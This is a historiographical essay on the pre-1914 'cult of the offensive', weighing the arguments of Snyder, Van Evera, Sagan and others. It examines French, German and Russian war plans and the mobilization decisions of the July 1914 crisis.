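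Foch had a partial answer. *Unjustly Accused*, Damien Fenton's defense of him, quotes passages in which Foch told infantry to advance under cover, warned that a few quick-firing guns could block an approach, and wanted "a storm of bullets" to drive the enemy to ground before any rush. If such fire made the defenders ten times less accurate, the attackers would lose 50 men to a rifle firing ten times a minute, no fewer than they had lost to the slow rifle. Success therefore depended on how well the attacker could suppress men in trenches, and the French army was badly equipped for that. In 1909 a General Staff representative told a parliamentary budget commission that the army, thank God, had no heavy artillery. By Fenton's figures, in 1914 it had about 3,800 light 75-millimeter field guns and 389 heavy guns, most of them obsolete. The 75 was excellent against troops in the open, but its shells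 were too light to do much harm to an entrenched enemy.

Foch knew that firing-range results seemed to favor the defense. He replied that peacetime trials measure only material things, since nobody can reproduce determination in an exercise. His example was the Battle of the Alma in the Crimea in 1854, where the French stormed steep ground held by the Russians. If an army replayed the battle in maneuvers, Foch wrote, the Russians would win. He had a point, because exercises do leave out fear. But an officer who accepted this argument could dismiss any measurement that favored the defense, so little could change his mind before a war.

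### The officers who knew about firepower

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years studying future war, calculated that 100 entrenched men could disable 336 of 400 attackers as they crossed 300 yards, and that attackers would need to outnumber the defenders by at least eight to one. He expected both sides to dig in, making the spade as important to a soldier as his rifle, and nobody would be able to cross the ground between the armies alive. With millions of men under arms and neither side able to win, the war would continue until food and credit ran out. Bloch called such a war impossible, meaning that no state could win one without ruining itself. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* quotes his prediction that an attempt to fight one would end in "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations."

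According to Bloch, the tsar had a council of experts at the war ministry examine his work. The experts found some mistakes but wanted every staff officer to have a copy. They strongly disagreed with him only about the bayonet. Bloch thought it was obsolete because armies would rarely get within a hundred yards of each other. General Dragomirov, a veteran of the old school, held that the bayonet would always decide the outcome in the end.

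In *Men against Fire*, the historian Michael Howard (1984) describes officers who understood the problem of firepower and looked to morale for the solution. The statements Van Evera collected fit this account well. The British Field Service Regulations of 1909 taught that modern conditions had enormously increased the value of moral quality, and Colonel Kiggell called moral attributes the primary causes of all great success. The French captain Georges Gilbert wrote that the offensive "doubles the energy of the troops." In 1920, after the war, Foch still called moral force the most powerful element in the strength of armies. He did so in a letter printed in the English edition of Ardant du Picq (1921), whose author was a French colonel who wrote about the psychology of battle and died in 1870.

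Part of this is sensible. The more dangerous the ground in front of a trench becomes, the harder it is to make men cross it, so an army without high morale can't attack. But morale doesn't stop bullets, and although it may keep 1,500 men running after 500 have fallen in the example above, 1,500 may still be too few. Gilbert's claim mattered a great deal because the defenders may be brave too, and an appeal to morale favors the attacker only if attacking itself raises morale.

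Recent wars gave armies ambiguous evidence about whether to attack. According to HistoryNet, every great power sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and staff officers studied their reports in great detail. The fighting showed how many men an entrenched army could kill, but the Japanese had attacked and won, despite heavy losses, while the Russians had mostly stood on the defensive. After the Boer War, too, British officers could remember that their frontal attacks had gone badly but that Britain had won.

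Military thinkers each drew lessons from the fighting in Manchuria that were largely in line with what they already believed. Schlieffen saw that the defense had grown stronger and concluded, according to *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, that attackers would have to try harder. Foch argued in the 1911 French edition of his lectures, *Des principes de la guerre*, that a commander now had to combine several separate battles into one result, because battles such as Mukden had covered more than 100 kilometers of front and lasted some ten days.

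The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi discussed the Russo-Japanese War at length in *How Germany Makes War*. Other tacticians had noticed that Japanese infantry often dug in as they advanced, and wanted attackers to cross open ground from trench to trench. Bernhardi thought this went much too far. He wrote that the Japanese had dug in either because they lacked the resolution to push on, even though the defenders' fire was weak, or because they wanted to secure the ground they had won before going further. He feared that advancing from trench to trench would turn mobile operations into "a war of positions."

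The Japanese victory was poor evidence that attacking gave an advantage. Bernhardi himself thought that the Japanese were fighting for their whole national future and that most Russians did not care about the Far East. If he was right, the side that attacked was also the more determined side, and nobody could tell from the result whether attacking or determination had mattered.

### Winning the firefight and winning the campaign

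Bernhardi is the most useful of these writers because he separated a tactical claim from a strategic one, which the slogans combine. The tactical claim concerns whether infantry holding a position beats the infantry attacking it. The strategic claim concerns whether an army does better in a war by attacking or by waiting for the enemy.

Bernhardi argued firmly that the defense had the tactical advantage. Defenders could choose ground with a clear field of fire, shoot lying down, and keep as many cartridges beside them as they liked, while attackers had only what they carried. The defenders' reinforcements could wait under cover, but the attackers' had to come up through the same fire as the first line. Every increase in range lengthened the ground attackers had to cross. He called machine guns "essentially a weapon for defence." He expected infantry attacks over open ground to fail as a rule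 unless the attackers had a large superiority or a way around the flank. His one exception was artillery, because the attackers' guns could stay hidden and shell a defending line that had to stay put, while the defenders' guns had to come into the open to follow a moving target.

In strategy, though, Bernhardi thought the attacker had the advantage. An attacker decides where the main blow will fall and can mass his best troops there, while the defender, not knowing the place, has to spread his forces and react late. Bernhardi thought larger armies made this worse for the defender because they took longer to shift. Turning a whole modern army to face an attack on its flank might take days, and the attacker could meanwhile beat its units one at a time as they arrived. He concluded that although the defense was the stronger form of fighting, the offensive was still "by far superior" in the war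 as a whole.

The two halves of that conclusion are compatible. A defender can win most of the firefights and still lose the campaign if the enemy comes around the end of his line. Machine guns and barbed wire are therefore not enough to refute Bernhardi, and the cult of the offensive was a mistake only if the strategic claim was also wrong. Van Evera notes in a footnote that Bernhardi and others drew this distinction, but calls the argument about large armies forced. That seems a little harsh, since large armies are slow to turn. But the attacker's army is just as large, and the defender has the railways. Snyder reports that in some of Schlieffen's own war games, the French used their railways to move troops across and defeat the German flank march.

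Bernhardi's claims about numbers are also hard to reconcile. He insisted that an attacker needs a very considerable superiority where he means to force a decision, yet a few pages later he expected Germany to fight enemies who greatly outnumbered it. Local superiority might resolve this, but he also complained that teaching people to believe in numbers would break the nation's self-reliance. He again relied on morale to make up for a lack of troops, writing that well-led soldiers of the right spirit could still beat an army more than three times their size.

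A political assumption, that strength would intimidate other states, supported the strategic one. Bernhardi thought that quick, decisive victories spread "a salutary fear," and he credited Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870 with keeping other powers from joining its enemies. Van Evera found the same expectation among German leaders, who tended to think that weaker states would give way to a strong one or join it. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, forecast in February 1914 that the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France. On August 3 Moltke still hoped to reach an understanding with Belgium once its government saw how serious the situation was. Conquest makes an attacker safer if it frightens off opponents, but if it brings in new enemies, each early success also adds to the danger he faces, and the case for a quick offensive is much weaker.

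### Snyder's three countries

Officers knew a great deal about firepower, so ignorance does not explain their plans well. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder (1984) examined what armies gained from planning to attack. The book covers France, Germany and Russia, and his article of the same year gives a shorter version.

French politicians and officers disagreed over who should serve and for how long. Republican politicians feared a coup by royalist or Bonapartist officers and wanted to shorten military service, at first from seven years to three. Officers feared that short service would leave them with an armed crowd. Both sides accepted that reservists and short-term conscripts could hold a position but that only disciplined, long-serving troops could attack. Officers therefore had a good argument for long service only if the army planned to attack. Gilbert was already arguing for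 the offensive on these grounds.

For a time, civilian war ministers who respected the army worked well with it. They persuaded it to accept three-year service, supported it on money and discipline, and drafted plans that mixed defense with attack. The Dreyfus Affair ended this cooperation. The army had convicted a Jewish captain of treason on false evidence and then resisted every attempt to clear him. A new war minister, General Louis André, appointed commanders for their politics, limited officers' powers of punishment, cut service to two years and wanted reservists to play a larger part in the war plans. Officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison responded by reviving Gilbert's ideas in a more extreme form.

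The dispute peaked in 1911, when General Victor Michel, the commander in chief, proposed to use reservists in a defensive line along the Belgian border, where the Germans came three years later. Joffre and other senior officers used Grandmaison's doctrine to discredit the plan, and Michel lost his post to Joffre. France raised military service back to three years in 1913. In Snyder's view, the doctrine had protected the professional army from the reformers, whether or not it would work against the Germans.

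German planners had no such enemies at home. Snyder titled the second of his two chapters on them in *The Ideology of the Offensive* "The 'Necessary' Is Possible," and he argues that they reasoned backward from what they needed. They were convinced that Germany could not survive a long war, so they concluded that it must be able to win a short one. Schlieffen and Moltke both saw the problems with the march through Belgium. It would strain supplies and might bring in new enemies, Russia might attack before Paris fell, the French might shift troops by rail, and Germany had too few soldiers for the job. These worries appear in early versions of the plan but, according to Snyder's article, disappear from later drafts, although nobody had resolved them.

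The staff had an alternative. In 1890 the elder Moltke, uncle of the man who led the army in 1914, had proposed dividing the army about equally between east and west and standing on the defensive. After Schlieffen took over in 1891, the staff would not consider it. When Austria-Hungary complained in 1912 about how little help it would get against Russia, German planners ran a war game of a full attack in the east. The French broke through in the west before the Germans could defeat Russia. But the players had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and cut the number of German defenders to an unrealistic level. In games around 1900, a small German force had stopped a French attack. The rigged game is better evidence of the planners' motives than any slogan, because people who simply believe that attack is best have no need to rig a test. Snyder can fairly read the rigging as the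 work of planners who were protecting a conclusion.

No one outside the German General Staff made its officers defend their war plan. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned that the plan violated Belgian neutrality. Jagow raised the issue later but dropped it after receiving a memorandum from the younger Moltke.

However, Snyder may have blamed the wrong general. In The Strategy Bridge, Michael Belil summarizes the historian Terence Holmes's argument that Schlieffen meant his great attack for a war against France alone. It required 48.5 army corps, roughly the whole field army plus extra troops, and Schlieffen preferred to counterattack in a two-front war. The younger Moltke then used the plan for a two-front war with 34 corps, trusting speed and surprise to make up for the missing 30 percent. If Holmes is right, self-persuasion still shaped the German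 plan, but it was mostly Moltke's self-persuasion rather than Schlieffen's.

Russia's generals disagreed about whom to attack. As late as 1910, General Yuri Danilov of the general staff drew up a purely defensive plan because he did not think Russia could beat Germany. By 1913 he wanted to invade East Prussia to keep Germany from crushing France while Russia looked on. General Mikhail Alekseev, responsible for the Austrian front, wanted to attack Austria-Hungary and was confident of winning. Most field commanders agreed because his plan led over flat, open country. Both men had powerful friends, and no civilian authority could choose between them, so Russia planned both offensives with too few troops for either. Snyder thinks either attack alone would have made military sense. In August 1914 the hurry to help France also led the Russians to split their force in East Prussia into two arms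 of a pincer, and the Germans defeated them.

Danilov, the pessimist of the two, moved from defense to attack because he feared what would happen to Russia after France was defeated. His motive doesn't fit the idea of a cult of the offensive.

### Why staffs prefer to attack

Snyder saw a bias behind all three stories that any professional army is likely to have. Officers train for war and come to expect it, so striking before the enemy grows stronger looks prudent to them. An attack is also easier to plan, because the attacker can write out the opening weeks in advance, train by train, while a defender has to wait and improvise. The elder Moltke accepted the need to improvise and denied that anyone could plan a whole campaign beforehand, but Schlieffen tried to do so.

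An offensive strategy also limits political interference. In a limited or defensive war, ministers will want to negotiate between battles and ask what each operation is for. A campaign that disarms the enemy in six weeks leaves them no time to do either. Snyder wrote that governments are most likely to leave the military alone when its goal is to "disarm the adversary quickly and decisively by offensive means." Offensive plans also help an army gain prestige and money, because a public that expects a short, cheap victory has a reason to pay for a large army. If the staff forecast years of stalemate, taxpayers might question whether the army was worth the money.

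Once one army has adopted the offensive, others tend to follow. Staffs read the same books and copy the armies they admire, and civilians are more willing to listen to them in tense periods. Sukhomlinov's remark of 1909 is a plain example of imitation, and the Belgian enthusiasts had taken their ideas from France.

Snyder argued that armies have these preferences in most periods and that civilians usually keep them in check. Before 1914 civilian control was weak. Ministers increasingly came from outside the aristocracy, while the officer corps was still largely aristocratic. Ministers also knew little about military affairs, and officers did not trust them.

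### How far the evidence goes

Selective quotation is easy, and Foch's book can be quoted accurately both to blame him and to defend him. In 1972, General James Marshall-Cornwall blamed Foch for the doctrine that did France so much harm in 1914, noting that he had taught more than 400 officers. Fenton responds by citing Foch's passages on cover and suppressing fire, and blames Grandmaison for turning a general principle into an automatic rule. But Fenton concedes that Foch was wrong to think superior numbers would silence the enemy's fire, which was the assumption behind his arithmetic.

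Some of the best-known lines are also weaker evidence than they look. Van Evera attributes a sentence from 1912 to Joffre, but it is almost the same as one at the start of the French regulations of 1913, which Fenton attributes mainly to Grandmaison. A reader who sees both may count one opinion twice. Van Evera also quotes General August von Keim, founder of the German Army League, as arguing that Germany should arm for attack. He took the quotation from an anthology of German war aims that the U.S. government printed in 1917, the year it declared war on Germany. Keim may well have written it, but the compilers were not trying to include cautious German views.

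A more basic problem is that nobody has counted the officers who favored defense. Michel, the elder Moltke and, in 1910, Danilov all planned to defend, and a researcher could presumably collect several pages of quotations from officers like them. The thesis depends on belief in the offensive having been widespread, but a list of officers who held that belief doesn't show how widespread it was.

If Snyder is right, there is another reason to doubt the quotations. A French officer who praised the offensive during a fight over the length of military service was arguing for his institution, and may not have believed everything he said. German officers who sounded confident in public sometimes forecast a long war in private. The two 1984 articles are therefore less alike than they seem, because Van Evera's argument depends on the officers having meant what they wrote, while Snyder's can explain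 the plans even if some officers had doubts.

Armies staked lives and money on their war plans, purchases and war games, so these are better evidence of what they believed than their statements are. France's shortage of heavy guns and the rigged German war game are hard to dismiss. But a plan to attack doesn't prove that its author thought attacking was easy, as Danilov's case shows.

A different weakness of Snyder's explanation is that relations between soldiers and civilians broke down differently in each of the three countries he studied. French politicians interfered with the army so much that it looked for protection, while German politicians hardly interfered at all. If too much control and too little both lead to the offensive, it is hard to say what kind of relationship would have prevented it. Snyder could answer that trust is what matters, and the French case supports him. Before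 the Dreyfus Affair, when ministers and generals cooperated, France had a plan that mixed defense and attack. After they fell out, it had a purely offensive plan, though it faced Germany in both periods. But there may have been other causes. Joffre replaced Michel just after a crisis with Germany over Morocco, and a government that feels threatened may turn to aggressive generals whether or not politicians and the army have quarreled in the past.

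Germany and Russia fit less well. The elder Moltke was as free of civilian control as Schlieffen, but he planned to defend. The change in 1891 was in who ran the general staff. In Russia, civilian control was no better in 1910, when the plan was defensive, than in 1912, when it was offensive. But by 1912 the army had recovered from its defeat by Japan, and the planners knew that Germany would send most of its forces west, which gave them a good military reason to attack.

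Snyder's theory is better at explaining why the plans were so reckless. In Germany and Russia, no outsider with authority asked whether there were enough troops, and in France, the general who had planned to use the reservists lost his job. That could be a common cause of overcommitment even if the countries decided to attack for different reasons. Scott Sagan later offered a rival common cause, the need to help allies whom a purely defensive army could not have saved. Sagan's explanation fits Danilov, who wanted to invade East Prussia to help France, at least as well as Snyder's does.

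## Testing the theory on the decisions of July 1914

If belief in the offensive helped cause the war, it should have influenced what governments did in the last ten days of the July crisis. To test this, Van Evera examined five acts: Russia's preliminary, partial and full mobilizations, France's preliminary measures, and Germany's attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège. The mobilizations matter because they pushed Germany toward mobilizing, and German mobilization meant an immediate invasion of Belgium.

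Few of the people involved left a frank record of their reasons, so Van Evera had to infer them. A leader who mobilizes preemptively should believe that a delay of a day or two is dangerous and that at least one side can prepare in secret for about that long. He will probably also try to hide his own preparations.

| Act | What leaders thought delay would cost | Whether they thought secrecy possible | Whether they acted secretly |
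|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's preliminary measures, July 25–26 | No estimate for this step | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's partial mobilization, July 29 | Austria might get ahead unnoticed | Yes, for Austria | No, Russia announced it |
| Russia's full mobilization, July 30 | Possible loss of the war | Yes, for Russia and Germany | They tried to |
| France's preliminary measures, July 25–30 | Ten to twelve miles of territory a day | Yes, for Germany | They tried to |
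| Germany's attack on Liège | Failure of the advance through Belgium | Yes, against Belgium | Yes |

### Russia and France

The Russian measures of July 25–26 are hard to judge. The French ambassador told Paris that secret preparations were starting in the military districts of Warsaw, Vilna and St. Petersburg, so the Russians evidently thought they could hide them. But this secrecy is most of the evidence that they saw an advantage in moving first, because nobody is on record that weekend saying what harm a day's delay would do.

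The partial mobilization fits the theory least well. Russia warned Austria-Hungary on July 27 that it would mobilize if Austrian troops entered Serbia, and then announced the measure to both Vienna and Berlin, whereas a state seeking a head start would normally conceal its plans. Fear of surprise did play some part in the decision. In 1912 the Russian army had been horrified to discover that Austria had mobilized in Galicia, next to the Russian frontier, without Russian intelligence noticing. In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2009) offers a simpler explanation, that Russia wanted to show Austria it would fight if necessary, but without alarming Germany. Russia had some reason to think this would work, because Jagow had told the French and British ambassadors on July 27 that Germany would not mobilize if Russia did so only against Austria. Two days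 later, however, Berlin warned that it would.

The evidence for preemption is much better for the full mobilization of July 30. General Yanushkevich, the chief of the Russian general staff, warned the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that Russia might lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword." The agriculture minister predicted "a certain catastrophe" if Russia delayed. Sazonov wrote in his memoirs that Germany could have called up much of its army quietly by sending reservists personal notices. He also seems to have thought that Russia could hide its own mobilization. On the morning of July 31, the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by bringing in a red mobilization poster from the streets.

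But this secrecy could reflect either a wish for a head start or an effort to avoid provoking anyone. According to the foreign ministry's own record, Sazonov wanted no public announcement because he did not want to worsen relations with Germany.

The generals also wanted full mobilization for a reason largely unrelated to speed. They told their ministers that no plan for a partial mobilization existed and that improvising one would disrupt the railways for any later move against Germany. Van Evera suspects that they exaggerated the difficulty because they thought a partial mobilization dangerous. Yanushkevich later explained that he and his colleagues had expected Germany to attack before Russia finished its armaments program, so leaving the German front open might have brought disaster. If so, Russia acted preemptively because it expected Germany to start a preventive war.

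Joffre feared a secret German mobilization more than anyone else in France. On July 28 he received a delayed dispatch, dated July 21, from the French ambassador in Berlin, and concluded that the Germans had been preparing unnoticed for at least seven days. Germany took its first announced measures only on July 29, and its planners did not think they could mobilize in secret. In his later lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, Van Evera concludes that secret mobilization was impossible and that a German memorandum obtained by French intelligence helped mislead Joffre.

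Joffre's fear was real, but it explains only part of what France did. French preparations began on July 25, three days before the dispatch arrived. The government held back general mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums, because it wanted Germany to bear the blame. The ministers had heard Joffre's warning that France would lose ground with each day of delay, but they still thought looking like the aggressor would be worse.

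### What a head start was worth

No government kept its preparations secret for long. Van Evera estimates that rivals detected signs of most major secret preparations in roughly 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in one to two days. German intelligence officers did not conclude that Russia's preliminary measures had begun until 4 p.m. on July 27, one and a half to two days after the orders went out. They seem to have taken about two days to discover the French measures. Germany responded to Russia's full mobilization, the most important of the three, in roughly 20 hours.

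Van Evera therefore estimates that a first mover could gain at most about two to four days. This is about double the response time because it compares going first with going second. A state that is two days ahead of its rival instead of two days behind has gained four days.

Leaders worried about delays of similar length. Moltke told the Austrians on July 30 that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse," and other officials spoke of one to three days. But General Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia, since the Germans would still finish first. At other times in the crisis he favored moving early.

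The lead from mobilizing first was small. The lecture notes use the historian Niall Ferguson's figures, in which mobilization multiplied the Russian and French armies by about 2.5 and the German and Austrian armies by about 2.8. If two equal armies grew this much over two weeks, a two-day start would give one an advantage of between 1.2 and 1.3 to 1 at first, falling to about 1.1 to 1 a week later. The reserve system and a day or two of secrecy created the lead, and belief in the offensive made it look decisive.

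Many of the most alarming statements come from generals who were trying to hurry civilians. Others come from memoirs whose writers had reason to present early mobilization as necessary. Van Evera calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure," which is cautious enough to allow for these motives.

### Why Liège made mobilization mean war

The attack on Liège is the clearest case of preemption among the five acts. The German army needed the railway through the city, with its bridges and tunnels intact. If Germany mobilized, Belgium would mobilize too and strengthen the city's fortress as a matter of routine. It might also guess what the Germans wanted and destroy the tunnels. The German plan therefore sent units of the standing army into Belgium immediately after the order to mobilize, long before the reservists were ready.

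German planners also wanted to attack early because they expected to lose a defensive war against larger numbers. Germany could mobilize faster than its combined enemies, so its odds would be best in the opening weeks.

The general staff hid the Liège attack from its own government to protect the surprise. Bethmann Hollweg and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, didn't know about it, and the Kaiser may not have known either. According to one account in Van Evera's lecture notes, the chancellor found out only on July 31, the day before Germany mobilized. He therefore could not have told other governments how little time they would have. His ultimatum to Russia threatened mobilization without explaining that this meant war, and Sazonov got the impression that it didn't. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought Russian and French mobilization was a reasonable precaution. He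 kept working on peace proposals that assumed diplomats could still negotiate once the armies had assembled.

Liège held out longer than the Germans had planned, but the Belgians had not properly prepared its defense, and the Germans took it in time to advance into France. Surprise was therefore a real advantage, but only to an army that had already decided to go through Belgium. If Germany had kept the elder Moltke's plan to defend in the west, it would not have needed Liège.

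### The fear of 1917

Prevention explains Germany's blank check to Austria-Hungary at the beginning of July better than preemption does. Preemption may explain the haste at the end of the month, but it can't explain a decision made when nobody was mobilizing. German leaders left plenty of evidence for the preventive motive. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke called war unavoidable and added, "the sooner the better." In May 1914 he told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austrian counterpart, that waiting would reduce their chances because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. Jagow recalled after the war that Moltke had also asked him that May for a policy that would provoke a war soon.

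Bethmann Hollweg was gloomier than Moltke but had the same fear. He said on July 7 that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. During the war, he conceded that it had been preventive in a certain sense. He also said that Germany's dealings with Serbia had been affected by the army's confidence that it could win in 1914 but not after Russia completed the railways. Austrian officials reasoned similarly. Count Leopold Berchtold, the foreign minister, expected Serbia to attack in two or three years, under conditions much worse for Austria.

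July 1914 also looked like a good opportunity for Germany. Austria-Hungary was certain to fight in a war that began in the Balkans, but it might have stayed out of one over a colony. German leaders hoped the assassination would give them a good enough excuse for war to keep Britain neutral.

Germany's leaders did not all want the same thing. Moltke wanted a war. Jagow wrote on July 18 that he did not desire a preventive war but that Germany should not shirk the conflict if it came. Van Evera thinks that, as a group, they preferred a war against France and Russia to the status quo, but preferred the status quo to a war that also included Britain. Moltke had also wanted war in 1912, when Germany did not go to war, so his wishes alone can't explain 1914.

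Van Evera argues that the fear of Russia depended on the cult of the offensive. His argument is most convincing about the railways, which would bring Russian troops to the frontier sooner. The German plan left the east thinly defended for about six weeks while most of the army fought France, so the plan created much of the pressure to fight before the railways were finished. But German generals could have feared Russia's much larger army even if they hadn't thought attack was easy.

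Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree in *New Light on 1914?* about how reasonable the German fear was and whether other governments shared it. Jervis thinks it was not unreasonable. The historian Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence suggesting that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, finds the same preventive thinking in Paris and St. Petersburg. Van Evera cites a remark that supports Trachtenberg's view. When the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was asked on July 29 whether war could be avoided, he reportedly said that avoiding it would be a great pity, because conditions would never be better. The political scientist Dale Copeland calls the parallel misleading. In his view, France and Russia would have preferred peace and mobilized only because they expected Germany to start a war within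 days. That would make their motive preemptive and Germany's preventive.

### Did leaders lose control?

According to a popular account of the July crisis, mobilization timetables forced governments into a war they had not chosen. Van Evera comes close to this view when he describes each country's precautions as triggering the next country's. Trachtenberg rejects the popular account. In 1991, as Zagare reports, he argued that Russia's leaders chose general mobilization even though they understood that it would probably mean war with Germany.

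Trachtenberg also doubts that military pressures overwhelmed diplomacy, because the continental governments had hardly tried diplomacy. Jervis and colleagues report that he was astonished by how little thought anyone gave to the terms of a settlement. Germany and Austria-Hungary never seem to have considered anything less than a local war against Serbia, and neither France nor Russia worked seriously on a way to punish Serbia while leaving it independent. His other argument, from bargaining theory, is that governments compromise because they fear war, so moves toward the brink are part of the bargaining.

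The actions of Tsar Nicholas II support Trachtenberg because they show that the tsar still controlled Russia's mobilization. He approved general mobilization on July 29, withdrew his approval that night when he heard that the Kaiser was trying to mediate, and approved it again the next day.

Still, a minister could know that mobilization would probably lead to war without knowing how quickly. Germany had warned Sazonov to stop mobilizing, so he had good reason to expect war, but nothing suggests that he knew of the German plan to seize Liège. The British understood even less. The charge that leaders misunderstood mobilization is therefore strong against the British, and against Bethmann Hollweg until the last day of July, but weak against the Russians.

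This weakens the case for an accidental war more than the case for a preemptive one. A government that is sure war is coming, and sees an advantage in moving first, will mobilize deliberately. Trachtenberg's account explains Russia's full mobilization better than any in which Sazonov blundered, and it easily accommodates Russian fears about a day's delay.

Historians also dispute who was reacting to whom on July 30. Trachtenberg thinks those who blame Germany underestimate how much it was responding to Russia. Van Evera's lecture notes put Germany's decision to mobilize at about 1 p.m., three hours before Russia decided on full mobilization. But Germany did not order its preliminary measures until the next day, just over an hour after it received reliable news of the Russian order, so the earlier decision may not have been final.

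### What Vienna and Berlin expected

Zagare explains the war with almost no reference to the offensive. He models the crisis as a game between a challenger (Austria-Hungary and Germany) and a defender (Russia and France). The challenger first decides whether to upset the status quo. If it does, the defender can give way, respond with a limited measure, or escalate at once. After a limited response, the challenger can settle or escalate, and if it escalates, the defender can do the same. Neither side knows for certain how far the other is willing to go.

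In the equilibrium that Zagare thinks fits 1914, the challenger acts because it expects the defender to give way. When the defender instead makes a limited response, the challenger has to judge whether the defender would fight a general war. If it thinks the defender would, it backs off. If it thinks the defender would not, it may escalate, and if it is wrong, a general war follows.

At first, German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to stand aside. The Kaiser believed that neither Russia nor France was ready to fight, and as late as July 25 Jagow thought that Britain, France and Russia all wanted to avoid war. Russia's partial mobilization changed German leaders' minds. At 2:55 a.m. on July 30, Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to negotiate directly with Russia, and five minutes later he sent a more desperate telegram. Some historians attribute this change to a warning from London that Britain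 would probably fight, but Trachtenberg argues that it began after Bethmann Hollweg knew of the Russian mobilization and before he had seen the warning.

In Vienna, by contrast, Berchtold still believed that he could keep Russia talking while the army crushed Serbia, and he put off each German request. On the night of July 31, after Russia had ordered full mobilization, Conrad told Moltke that he was not sure whether the Russians were merely threatening.

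A mistaken guess about Russia's willingness to fight best explains Austria's ultimatum, its declaration of war on Serbia and its refusal to halt in Belgrade. A better understanding of trenches and machine guns would not have corrected that guess.

The history in Zagare's article is more persuasive than the model. He chose the equilibrium that matched what the governments believed and did, so the match is not an independent test. He also assumes that Germany preferred the status quo to a war with France and Russia, which historians dispute. Berlin may not have been confident that Russia would back down, either. According to Van Evera's lecture notes, most of the Germans involved saw an even chance that the crisis would bring war with Russia. Preventive thinking helps explain why they accepted those odds, since many thought a war in 1914 would be better than one in 1917.

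### Why Russia did not wait

The political scientist Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan asked in 2016 why Russia did not play for time if its chances against Germany were improving every year. According to the logic of windows, it should have made large concessions in 1914 and put off any war until its army program was complete.

Russia did try this to some extent. Zagare reports that on July 24 its ministers agreed to ask Austria for a longer deadline and to encourage Serbia to accept as many of the demands as possible. They even wanted to advise the Serbs not to resist an invasion. But they also decided in principle to mobilize against Austria if its troops marched on Belgrade.

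Waiting would have hurt Russia. Sazonov counted on Serbia and Bulgaria for half a million soldiers to guard the Balkans. He feared that if Austria took over Serbia, Bulgaria would be next, and Russia would then face its enemies on the Black Sea. By 1917 Russia would have had more soldiers but perhaps fewer allies. Russian leaders also thought they could not abandon Serbia and remain a great power. Waiting might not have kept the peace either, if Yanushkevich was right that Germany wanted a war before the Russian program was finished.

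Van Evera attributes the fear that Balkan states would fall one after another to the cult of the offensive, because that fear rests on the belief that conquest is easy. This is plausible for Constantinople and the Black Sea, but Russia's concern for its standing didn't depend on any view of the offensive. The logic of windows therefore explains Germany's and Austria's willingness to fight in 1914 much better than Russia's.

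### Would the conflict have stayed local?

Van Evera concludes that if Europe's leaders had understood the power of the defense, the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would in all likelihood have been "a minor and soon-forgotten disturbance." Germany could have trusted its defenses and let Russia finish its army program. Each state could have waited longer to mobilize while its rivals prepared. Armies that did mobilize might have gone to their own trenches, on one frontier at a time. Britain could more easily have warned Germany and restrained Russia, and everyone would have had more time to correct mistakes. Van Evera thinks this holds even if Germany was bent on expansion, because its hope of expanding also rested on the belief that conquest was easy.

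This counterfactual changes many things at once, and some of those changes seem unlikely. Without the cult, Austria would still have wanted to destroy Serbia, a much smaller state, and might still have misjudged Russia. Russia would still have had an ally to protect, and it could have done little for Serbia without threatening Austria. A serious confrontation between the two empires therefore seems likely either way. The same governments had held much the same beliefs about attack during earlier crises that ended without a general war, so the cult was evidently not enough to cause one by itself.

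Van Evera's more modest claim is easier to defend. He argues that the war might have stayed in Eastern Europe if Germany had adopted a limited plan for fighting only in the east. This requires changing only the plan that turned a conflict with Russia into an invasion of Belgium. Germany could then have mobilized without attacking at once, and Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams to Vienna would have had more time to take effect. The extra time would have helped little if, as Lieber argues, German leaders wanted the war. France might also have attacked to help Russia, and Van Evera thinks Britain would have joined the war even without the invasion of Belgium. But the French government would have had to start the fighting in the west itself, which it had been careful to leave to Germany in the last days of July.

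## Was it a mistake to plan to attack?

France would have had good reason to attack in the west even if Germany had gone to war only in the east, because France expected to face Germany alone if Russia lost. The American political scientist Scott Sagan based the best-known criticism of the cult-of-the-offensive theory, *1914 Revisited* (1986), on such reasoning. He agreed that the war plans made the July crisis harder to control, but he thought the theory exaggerated how likely the attacks were to fail and neglected the political reasons for planning them.

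### Why allies needed offensives

Germany and Austria-Hungary lay between France and Russia, so neither ally could send an army to join the other's. Each could help the other only by attacking Germany. Sagan saw similar commitments elsewhere. Russia had to threaten Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, and Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. Even a government that wanted no new territory could therefore need an army able to attack.

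The help also had to come early, since Germany could beat one enemy and then move its troops by rail to face the other. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes a 1910 conversation between the Russian and French military attachés in Berlin. The Russian wanted to attack only after Russia had finished mobilizing, about two weeks behind France, and cited Napoleon's principle of acting with all one's forces united. The Frenchman replied that for two allied armies the principle meant attacking when together they could do the most. Within a few years the Russian staff had adopted the French view, and it began to warn in its planning documents that Germany might rout France at once, make a separate peace and then be free to act in the east.

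Sagan also argued that a purely defensive French plan would have weakened deterrence, because Germany could then have attacked Russia with little to fear in the west. He pointed to 1938 and 1939, when France had a defensive strategy and could do little for its allies in Eastern Europe as Hitler moved against them, which left France less secure. He accepted that defensive doctrines in 1914 would have greatly reduced the incentive to preempt, but objected that they would also have made it safer to attack a weak or isolated state.

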